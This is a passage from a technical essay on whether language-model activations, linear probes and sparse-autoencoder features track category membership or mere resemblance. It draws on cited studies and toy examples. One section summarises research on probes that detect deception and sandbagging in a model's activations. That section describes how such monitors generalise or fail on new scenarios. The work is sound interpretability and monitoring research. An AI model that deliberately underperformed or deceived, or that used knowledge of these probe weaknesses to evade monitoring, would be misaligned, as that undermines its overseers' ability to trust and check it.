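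Overall, the sparse features did not match human categories better than ordinary activations did. Across eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B, the best layer's AMI was between 0.30 and 0.49 for ordinary activations and between 0.22 and 0.47 for sparse features. The features did slightly better in three of the Gemma models, but only with some of the autoencoders available for each. Bolik and colleagues got scores of only 0.06 to 0.12 for static embeddings. They used a slightly different clustering algorithm and some different models, but their result makes the low figures in Shani and colleagues' appendix more believable than the 0.45 in the main text.

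The correlations between feature overlap and human typicality ratings were near zero in most categories. The overlaps did correlate with the cosine similarities of the activations at the same layer, so they reflected some of the model's own similarity structure but little of the human one.

This is limited evidence about the features themselves, because Jaccard similarity records whether a feature is active but not how strongly, and typicality is a matter of degree. If "robin" and "penguin" activated the same bird feature at different strengths, the measure would not capture the difference.

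Feature sets are also unstable. In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues gave each of 200 nouns up to five adjectives. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the features that had been active on the noun switched off, although the researchers had expected "yellow shovel" to keep the features of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". A yellow shovel is as much a shovel as any other, so a drop in feature overlap isn't by itself a sign that something belongs to a different category.

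### Concepts derived from descriptions

A model's clusters might match human categories simply because people describe the members of each category in similar ways. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, although they were studying a different question. They took descriptions from THINGS, a database of everyday object concepts, and had Llama-3-70B predict the word for each, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Before each description, they gave the model other descriptions with their correct words as examples. The model produced the exact word 79.5 percent of the time with one example and 89.5 percent with 24.

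Xu and colleagues then examined the activations the model had formed from the descriptions. They sorted the objects into categories such as animals and food by comparing each activation with a prototype of each category. The resulting categories matched the human labels 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for FastText, a set of static word embeddings. The activations also predicted people's ratings of objects on scales such as how fast various animals are. The correlation was above 0.5 in 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale.

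The activations were less good at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52.4 percent of the time, against a ceiling of about 67.7 percent estimated from how often people agreed with each other. They failed mostly where people seemed to be judging by colour or texture. These properties would be the hardest to learn from text, and they are a large part of many stereotypes. A model trained on text may therefore have a stereotype of gold that depends more on what people write about gold than on what gold looks like.

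The study shows that a model can build well-organized categories from descriptions, without seeing the objects or being given their names. But the resulting activations may contain more than the descriptions, because once the model has recognized the moon from "Earth's natural satellite", it can draw on anything else it has learned about the moon. Finding out whether the activations include such knowledge would require descriptions of lookalikes such as pyrite, which resembles gold.

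### What follows from clusters and gradients

Neither test covers enough of the four combinations of being a bird and looking like one. Clustering mostly compares birds with things like furniture and vehicles, which neither are birds nor look like them. A model that represented only "small flying animal" would still separate most birds from chairs. The typicality test compares typical birds, such as robins, with atypical ones, such as penguins, but it doesn't deliberately include lookalikes that aren't birds. A bat occasionally appears, but it can't serve as a lookalike if the researchers count it as a bird.

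Even a strong typicality gradient would be compatible with complete knowledge of membership. Someone can think that 7 is a better example of an odd number than 447 while knowing that both are odd. Similarly, in the toy example, the robin and the penguin both score 3 along direction B, which separates birds from non-birds. But if the activation for "bird" were the same as the robin's, the robin's similarity to it would be 1 and the penguin's would be 0.96, with the difference coming entirely from the other two numbers in their activations.

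The lack of a typicality gradient also doesn't show that a representation tracks instances. Random numbers would have no correlation with typicality on average, even though they contain no information about birds. Similarities might also depend on how common a word is, how it is spelled, or where the animal lives. The near-zero correlations in Shani et al. and Bolik et al. are therefore weak evidence against one kind of stereotype-like organization, and no evidence for organization by category membership.

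Poor clusters are just as inconclusive. Suppose we shrink the third number in each toy activation to a tenth of its size, so that the robin becomes (2, 1, 0.3) and the bat becomes (1.5, 1, −0.3). Their similarity rises from −0.38 to 0.95. An algorithm that divides the activations into two clusters would now group the robin, penguin and bat together and leave the trout on its own. Yet the third number is still positive for both birds and negative for both non-birds, so the activations still separate them perfectly.

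A better distance test would include all four combinations of membership and resemblance, and compare how close penguins and bats are to "bird". If penguins were closer, and the items were well matched, that would be some evidence that membership affects the activations. If bats were closer, resemblance would have more influence than membership on the overall similarity, but the activations might still contain accurate information about membership. Cosine similarity combines every dimension into one number, so large differences in size or habitat can hide a small difference in membership. Detecting that difference requires a method that can isolate one direction.

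## What a linear probe's accuracy shows

One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is about a bird. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Accuracy on new examples doesn't prove that the model represents birds, because the probe may have found something that merely tends to accompany them.

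### From labelled examples to a concept vector

The researcher starts with examples labelled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. She runs each example through the model and saves an activation from a chosen layer. For text, this may be the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. In logistic regression, the usual method, it then converts the total into a probability:

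$$P(\text{concept}\mid z)=\sigma(v\cdot z+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $z$ is the activation, $v$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, so the probe predicts that the concept is present whenever the total is positive.

Training adjusts $v$ and $b$ to make the average loss small:

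$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives it. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label adds about 0.11 to the sum, while a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes are costly.

Finally, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Accuracy on the training examples means little because an activation may contain thousands of numbers, and with only a hundred examples, some direction usually separates them perfectly, even if only by chance.

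Dividing $v$ by its length gives the concept vector, which is the probe's direction for the concept. Many papers call it a concept activation vector, a term Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. You can also get a concept vector without logistic regression by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples.

### Missed information and missing information

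Suppose a researcher trains a probe on only the robin and the trout from the toy example. With two training points, the boundary that leaves the widest margin lies halfway between them, and $v$ points from the trout to the robin. The table gives each animal's total, rescaled so that the robin gets 1 and the trout gets −1. The last column repeats this for the version in which the third number is a tenth as large.

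| Animal | Original activations | Third number shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 |
| Penguin | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Bat | −0.82 | 0.45 |
| Trout | −1 | −1 |

With the original activations, the probe classifies all four animals correctly, although its training data included no penguins or bats. With the shrunken number, it classifies the bat as a bird, and with more confidence than it does the penguin. The activations still contain the membership information, but the robin and the trout now differ more in the first two numbers than in the shrunken one, so the probe relies mainly on the first two.

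Another model might have no information about membership. If its activations contained only the score along direction A, no cutoff would separate the birds from the non-birds, because the bat scores higher than the penguin.

A probe trained on robins and trout could be perfectly accurate on more robins and trout in either model. Better training examples would fix the probe for the first model but not for the second, which lacks what the probe needs. A researcher can't tell from an ordinary accuracy score which of these situations she is in, or whether she is in either.

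### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe could be if it learned only correlates of a concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't, and tested it on another 100 of each.

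In the second stage for horses, for example, the researchers ran the ordinary horse probe on more images without horses until they had 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe, labelling these 50 false positives "horse" and using the original negative images for comparison, so none of its training images contained a horse. They tested it on the same held-out images as the first probe, half of which contained horses.

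On average over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81 percent of the time and the false-positive probes 74 percent, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The two concept vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. (The last step of the printed algorithm trains the second probe on the whole pool of spare negative images instead of the false positives. This is presumably a slip, since such a probe would have nothing to learn and would score about 50 percent.)

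Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that help predict a concept but aren't causally necessary for it. In their visualizations, the car probe responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars. The building probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there is a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors.

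The 74 percent figure is strong evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe has learned, but weaker evidence about how much of the ordinary probes' accuracy is spurious. The researchers used the first probe's mistakes to select the second probe's training images, so the two probes' vectors were bound to be somewhat similar. The false positives might also be lookalikes. For example, a false positive for "horse" might be a donkey, which has hooves and a mane. A probe trained on donkeys would learn real features of horses, though not ones that distinguish horses from donkeys, and those features could be enough to score 74 percent on an ordinary test.

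A cosine of 0.62 also sounds larger than it is. For two vectors of length 1 with that cosine, the component they share accounts for 0.62², or about 38 percent, of either one's squared length. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried removing this component from the ordinary vector:

$$v_{\text{cured}}=v_{\text{ordinary}}-(v_{\text{fp}}\cdot v_{\text{ordinary}})\,v_{\text{fp}}$$

For cars, this made the roads and vegetation much less prominent in the visualizations. Some evidence also suggested that the ordinary vectors had captured part of the intended concept. Moving activations along the "dog" vector raised ResNet50's predictions for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, compared with roughly 50 percent for most other classes.

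### Measuring whether a probe found the right thing

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to use alongside accuracy. The first, hard accuracy, is the probe's accuracy on test images after the researchers replace each background with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept. For example, a horse probe that relies on pasture should do badly when a kitchen replaces the pasture.

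The second is a segmentation score. Because a linear probe just adds up contributions, one can work out how much each region of the image contributed to the total. The score is the share of the positive contributions that come from inside the object's outline:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i\cdot\phi_i^{+}}{\sum_{h,w}\phi_{i,h,w}^{+}}$$

Here $\phi_i^+$ is the map of positive contributions for image $i$, and $m_i$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the object and 0 elsewhere.

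The third is robustness to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour or replacing its background. If a change shifts the activation by $\Delta z$, the measure is

$$R=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}$$

which equals 1 if the shift never has any component along the concept vector.

The researchers applied these measures to several kinds of probe. One kind, the segmentation probe, learns from outlines of the object as well as the whole-image labels that ordinary probes use.

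| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Segmentation, ignoring position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

Hard accuracy is the most revealing of the three. With new backgrounds, the ordinary probes did little better than guessing, and even the best probes were right only 61 percent of the time. However, a horse cut out and placed in a kitchen looks odd, and ResNet50 may process the whole image differently as a result. Some of the drop may therefore come from other changes in the activations rather than from the probe's use of pasture.

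The other two measures are harder to interpret. A segmentation score of 0.16 would be no better than chance for objects that fill 16 percent of the picture, and much better than chance for smaller ones. The robustness scores are high for every method, probably because almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions are close to perpendicular. The ordinary probes scored 0.938 for robustness to new backgrounds, even though those backgrounds almost eliminated their accuracy.

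None of the measures tests for stereotypes in Putnam's sense. They mostly test whether the probe relies on the object or on its surroundings, such as the pasture around a horse, whereas a stereotype describes the object itself. A probe can ignore the background and still respond only to an object's usual appearance. The segmentation probe for cars, for instance, picked out shiny metal. Similarly, a gold probe that used only the lump and not the stream bed would still classify pyrite as gold.

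Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also argue that it is easy to detect when a concept isn't linearly present in the activations, because the probe will have poor accuracy. But that holds only if the activations don't contain a good correlate of the concept either. If a network represented shiny yellow metal and nothing more about gold, a gold probe would still have excellent accuracy on jewellery and gravel.

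### Where the labels come from

Photographs of horses are easy to label, but for more abstract concepts, researchers sometimes have a language model write and label the examples. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

The researchers first wrote a definition of each concept. Ambition, for example, was a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or a result through effort, skill or courage. They then took short passages from old books and had GPT-4o write two new passages with the same structure as each. For ambition, one passage was supposed to make it "obvious" and the other to have nothing to do with it. GPT-4o labelled every passage according to the definition under a separate prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs whose two labels differed. They also removed pairs that contained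 words such as "ambitious" or "aspire". This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each concept.

A probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B detected ambition with 92 percent accuracy. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and the held-out examples, so the figure measures how often the probe agrees with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had labelled passages by how well they fitted its stereotype of ambition, a probe that learned the same stereotype would score 100 percent, and one that followed the definition would do worse.

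Abdelwahab and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels, and the two agreed on 92 to 98 percent of examples, depending on the concept. This is reassuring about clear cases. For ambition and envy, though, four people labelled the examples, and the researchers dropped those with too much disagreement or doubt before making the comparison, which reduced the ambition set from 397 examples to 360. Unclear examples are where one would most expect a stereotype and a definition to give different answers. For investigation and democracy, the human labels came from a single person.

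One published pair for ambition illustrates the problem. The positive example describes a startup founder who turned out to be an innovator and had been pioneering technology for global events. The negative example describes an elderly gentleman who had been curating artefacts for a museum. The definition of ambition requires a desire, but neither passage mentions what the person wants. The founder fits the stereotype of an ambitious person better.

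The instructions also cover only two cells of the four-cell test: typical members, in which ambition is obvious, and dissimilar non-members, which have nothing to do with ambition. The prompt for negative examples even ruled out the opposite of ambition. The dataset therefore wasn't designed to include lookalikes, such as someone who works day and night only to pay off a debt, or atypical members, such as a shy clerk who quietly plans to run the company.

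With examples like these, a probe can do well from word choice alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe on the average of each passage's static token embeddings, which contains no information about word order. The probe detected ambition with 87 percent accuracy.

They also tested their probes on 32-sentence stories in which the concept appeared in only two sentences. On average, the output of a probe on the latest token's activation rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell below it afterwards. A probe on the running average of all activations did not show this pattern. The first probe was evidently responding to local changes in the text. But GPT-4o had written and labelled these stories too, so the test doesn't show whether the probe was responding to ambition or to GPT-4o's usual way of conveying it.

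Unlike gold, ambition can't be identified with a chemical test, so the best way to avoid this circularity is to have several people apply the definition to difficult cases.

### What control tasks can rule out

A probe might learn the concept from its training labels, in which case its accuracy would reflect the probe's own learning rather than what the model represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang discussed this problem in 2019 and proposed control tasks, which check whether a probe can succeed when the data contain nothing meaningful to find.

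Abdelwahab and colleagues randomized either the labels or the input tokens in the training data, then tested the resulting probes on the original test set. Accuracy fell to around 50 percent in both cases. They took this as evidence that the original probes depended on information in the activations and on a meaningful relationship between activations and labels.

The shuffled-label test is very easy to pass, because shuffling breaks the connection between the activations and everything the labels went with, including membership, resemblance and individual words. A probe that had learned only "startups and athletes" would also fall to 50 percent accuracy. The test shows that the original probe found some real pattern, but not which one.

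The second control limited the size of the probe. The researchers used principal component analysis to keep only the few perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. A linear probe has one weight for each dimension, so this left it with much less capacity to learn.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
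| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

The information about ambition is therefore easy to extract, and a small probe is unlikely to have computed the concept by itself. But a stereotype may be even easier to extract than membership. Suppose we take the toy activations with the shrunken third number and keep only the direction along which they vary most. The bat then lands between the robin and the penguin, so no cutoff separates the birds from the others. Restricting a probe in this way can remove the information about membership while leaving the information about resemblance.

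### Whitening and choosing components

Size and variance also affect what an unrestricted probe learns. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why. When some direction separates the training examples perfectly, many others usually do too, and logistic regression tends towards the one with the widest margin. This amounts to choosing the separating direction with the smallest cost

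$$\sum_k\frac{u_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activations along the $k$-th principal component, and $u_k$ is the probe's weight on that component once it has been rescaled to a variance of 1. Because each squared weight is divided by the variance, relying on a component that varies a lot is cheap. Spurious features, such as the background of a photograph, often vary a lot.

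Whitening removes this preference. Before training the probe, the researcher centres the activations, removes the correlations between their dimensions, and rescales them so that every component has the same variance. The researcher doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, or even to know that there is one.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, an image dataset where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has the following composition.

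| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,486 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,069 |

A rule that used only the background would be right for 95 percent of these images but wrong for every image in the two small groups. The researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the probe's accuracy in whichever of the four groups it does worst on. Whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing.

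It also helped with CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and most photographs of blond people show women. It made no significant difference for MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how one sentence relates to another and negation words such as "not" often accompany contradictions. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that the probe may need them for the task.

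Whitening therefore helps if the misleading feature varies more than the right one, which is not guaranteed. In the toy example with the shrunken third number, whitening would stop the first two numbers from dominating. In the original version, the third number varies most, which helps the probe, so whitening would weaken the probe's preference for membership.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Yoo and Skapars (2026), examines whether the information a probe needs is present when the probe fails on new data. Yoo and Skapars trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations, using role-playing scenarios in which the model was honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on two scenarios about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. GPT-4o labelled the responses, so the same concern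 about the source of the labels applies.

The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training and components | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components selected by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
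| Trained on role-playing, components selected using labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Yoo and Skapars also trained probes directly on each new dataset, using the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. These probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations evidently contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses, and the original probe had learned the wrong direction. That information may not have been about deception, though, because a probe trained on insider trading could learn correlates specific to that scenario.

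The last row of the table is better evidence. For those probes, labels from the new data helped choose about 15 components, but the weights came entirely from the role-playing data. Something in those components distinguished honest from deceptive responses in both settings.

Finding the right components is harder without labels from the new data. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, had it describe the contrast, and asked it to rate how well that contrast would generalize. Keeping the 19 components with the top rating closed 78 percent of the gap for insider trading reports but only 25 percent for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one source of training data, and didn't check whether altering the selected components would change the model's behaviour.

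### A probe test for membership

These results suggest a way to use probes to investigate stereotypes. Researchers could train one probe on only typical members and dissimilar non-members, such as robins and trout, and a second on equal numbers from all four cells. They could then test both probes on new items from all four cells and report the accuracy in each. The results for atypical members and lookalikes are the informative ones.

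| First probe on atypical members and lookalikes | Second probe on the same cells | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The activations contain membership information, and typical examples are enough for a probe to find it |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | The activations contain membership information, but the first probe learned resemblance |
| Mostly wrong | About half right | The probe can find only resemblance at this layer |

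The second probe needs enough unusual cases to learn from. Holstege and colleagues did a similar balanced retraining on Waterbirds, where the smallest group in the validation set had 13 images, so a balanced sample could contain at most 52. The test cells also need to be large. With 50 items in a cell, a probe with chance-level accuracy will score between about 36 and 64 percent in 19 out of 20 tests.

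The new items should also be of kinds that don't appear in the training set. If penguins appear in both the training and test sets, the second probe can learn that the word "penguin" goes with the label "bird". It would be better to train on penguins and bats and test on kiwis and flying squirrels, or on descriptions of individual animals that don't name the species. Running the same probes on averaged static embeddings would show how much of the accuracy comes from word choice alone.

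In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a test with some of these features, but on the plausibility of events rather than natural kinds. They sorted events into four categories. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they found a direction by averaging the differences between the activations of matched sentences. They then applied the directions to expert-labelled sentences from other researchers' datasets.

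In some of these sentences, word association favours the wrong answer. "Microscope" is associated with "scientific research", but a microscope funding research is inconceivable, while a traveller funding it is only improbable. Other pairs used the same words in a different order, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, so an average of static embeddings would be identical for both sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions distinguished the categories at least as well as the models' sentence probabilities did. Lepori and colleagues report that this also held for the pairs designed to mislead alone.

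This is some of the best evidence that a direction can track a category when superficial cues point the other way. The test is easier than the one proposed here, because it only compared the scores of two sentences, while a probe for membership has to classify each item by itself. Scores along the direction separating probable from improbable events also correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely the events were. A single direction can therefore both distinguish two categories and reflect differences of degree.

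Even if a second probe did well in all four cells, it might have combined several separate facts, such as whether an animal has feathers and whether it has fur, into a direction that the model doesn't use. To check this, a researcher would have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. If the second probe did badly, the membership information might still be in another layer or in a form that no single direction can capture.

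## What sparse features detect and what their labels claim

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features without the labeled examples of a chosen category that a probe needs for training. Researchers then name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name is a hypothesis about what the feature detects. If those inputs are all typical birds, researchers can label the feature "birds" even though it misses most unusual ones.

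### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on another model's activations, usually from a single layer. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder uses $f$ to rebuild $x$ as closely as it can:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

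Training sets the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. There are usually more features than dimensions in the activation, and sometimes over a million features.

Training makes the following loss small:

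$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity so that only a few features fire on each input. Some versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the $k$ strongest features. L0 is the average number of features that fire on an input.

For example, suppose a dictionary contains only directions A and B from the toy example, with no constants. The robin's activation was (2, 1, 3), which scores 2.0 along A and 3 along B. The decoder rebuilds it as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 3). The squared error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and if $\lambda$ is 0.1, the sparsity term adds 0.5. The bat scores −3 along B, which ReLU turns into 0, so feature B fires for the two birds and not for the bat or the trout.

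Nothing in the loss refers to birds, so a feature for birds will appear only if it helps rebuild activations with few features active at once. The same is true of a feature for small flying animals.

### How a feature gets its label

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard way of labelling features automatically. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect passages that activate the feature. A language model reads these passages and describes what they have in common. A second language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will activate in new text. The feature's interpretability score is based on the accuracy of these predictions.

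In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a feature fires on the following numbers of items in a four-cell test with 100 items per cell.

| | Resembles typical birds | Does not resemble them |
|---|---|---|
| **Bird** | 90 | 20 |
| **Not a bird** | 30 | 0 |

Two common measures describe how well the feature detects birds. Precision is the share of the items it fires on that are birds, and recall is the share of birds that it fires on:

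$$\text{precision}=\frac{110}{140}\approx0.79,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{110}{200}=0.55$$

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is about 0.65 here. The membership effect is 0.40 and the resemblance effect is 0.50, so the feature responds somewhat more to resemblance than to membership.

Yet the examples that activate the feature most strongly might all be robins, sparrows and finches. A language model that read them would reasonably label the feature "birds", but "small animals that fly and perch" would fit the examples just as well.

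The second step might not catch the mistake either, because ordinary text contains few penguins and bats. If a sample had 900 typical birds, 100 atypical birds, 100 lookalikes and 900 dissimilar animals, the same feature would have 0.97 precision and 0.83 recall. The description "birds" would correctly predict the feature's behaviour for 90 percent of the animals.

### Texts that a feature misses

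A feature's top examples show where it fires but not where it fails to fire. Tian and colleagues measured one kind of failure, which they call poor sensitivity. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the 10 that did so most strongly, and had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 similar passages. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that seemed easiest to interpret, with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on half or fewer of the new passages resembling their own examples, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

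To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, people compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which passages were generated. They rated 79 percent of these passages "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that had activated the feature.

The 6 percent figure may be too low for features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and features that often stopped firing when the passage was cut short. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features, and they note that these exclusions may favour simpler features.

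In preliminary experiments, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini the feature's label, an automatically written description, along with the examples. This made the new passages *less* likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they thought the descriptions were sometimes too general.

High sensitivity doesn't mean that a feature tracks category membership, though. If a feature's examples are all about robins and sparrows, the new passages will probably be about similar birds. The invented feature could have a sensitivity of about 0.9 while missing 80 percent of atypical birds. To find those misses, a researcher would have to look for unusual members of the category instead of starting from the feature's own examples.

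### Feature absorption

If a "bird" feature doesn't fire on penguins, the autoencoder may have moved the information about birds into a separate penguin feature. The missing activation therefore doesn't show that the model fails to represent penguins as birds, or does so only weakly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this effect "feature absorption".

This happens because training penalises feature activity. Suppose a model represents a penguin as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, "bird" and "penguin". An autoencoder could use two features, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. Or it could give the penguin feature a direction halfway between the two and use it alone, at a strength of about 1.41. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Training therefore favours a "bird" feature that fires on birds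 except penguins.

Chanin and colleagues showed this in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, just as every penguin is also a bird. The autoencoder's latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

They then looked for absorption in real language models, using the first letters of words because the right answers are known. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A feature specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main feature's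 was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction.

When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. The effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. This is good evidence that the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter. They found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

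Some definitions of absorption are too broad to help with the question about penguins. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts it as absorption whenever a general feature fails to fire on part of a more specific concept. A feature that followed the bird stereotype would also meet that definition. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a stricter test, which also requires that a probe classify the missed case correctly and that another active feature point in a similar direction to the probe. Even with this test, the probe's training data should not include penguins.

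The examples a feature misses can also help show whether absorption or resemblance explains the misses. Absorption affects subcategories that have their own features, and these can be typical examples, as "short" is of words that start with S. For birds, they could include robins and chickens as easily as penguins. If a bird feature misses all three but fires on obscure songbirds and obscure flightless birds, absorption is the more likely explanation. If it misses flightless birds whether or not they have their own features, it probably follows resemblance to a typical bird.

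### Dictionary size and the number of active features

Chanin and colleagues doubted that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity would solve the problem. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a large enough autoencoder with a suitable level of sparsity will recover both general and specific features.

They use pets as an example. If an autoencoder has only one feature for pets, that feature will fire on all of them. If it has two, the best choice is one feature for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", with no general pet feature. With three, it can have the general feature again, plus one for dogs and one for cats.

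Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and looked for the best feature for each of a set of known categories. For one of the models, the table shows the recall of the best "starts with a" feature on words that begin with each of three pairs of letters.

| Features in the dictionary | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
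|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature misses most of these words in the medium dictionary but recovers in the large one. The dip went away when Peng and colleagues allowed more features to fire in the smaller dictionaries, so the main cause may have been that too few were allowed to fire.

Peng and colleagues also tested a hierarchy of biological species, where the average F1 score at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features. This is encouraging for a test that uses natural kinds, but an average over categories doesn't show whether a feature for a group of animals detects atypical members as well as typical ones. The results come from embedding models, and the researchers suggest testing the internal layers of language models next.

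Tian and colleagues found that larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity. They averaged over all the features that passed their filters, while Peng and colleagues used labelled data to pick the best feature for each category. The two results are compatible if a larger dictionary contains both a better bird feature and a greater proportion of unreliable features.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also shows that if the limit on activity, L0, is too low, an autoencoder mixes together features that tend to occur together. One simulation used data created from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features, but one with an L0 of 5 learned only mixtures. At an L0 of 5, the mixtures had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features, so training pushes the autoencoder toward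 the mixtures. An L0 of 18 also produced some mixtures, but many of the features were still correct.

This could make a model seem to rely on a stereotype when it doesn't. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "bird" and "flies", and an autoencoder with too low an L0 learns a single feature whose direction is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. If its encoder uses the same mixture, a robin scores 1.4, a penguin 0.8 and a bat 0.6. The feature responds almost as strongly to the bat as to the penguin, although the model represents the two properties separately.

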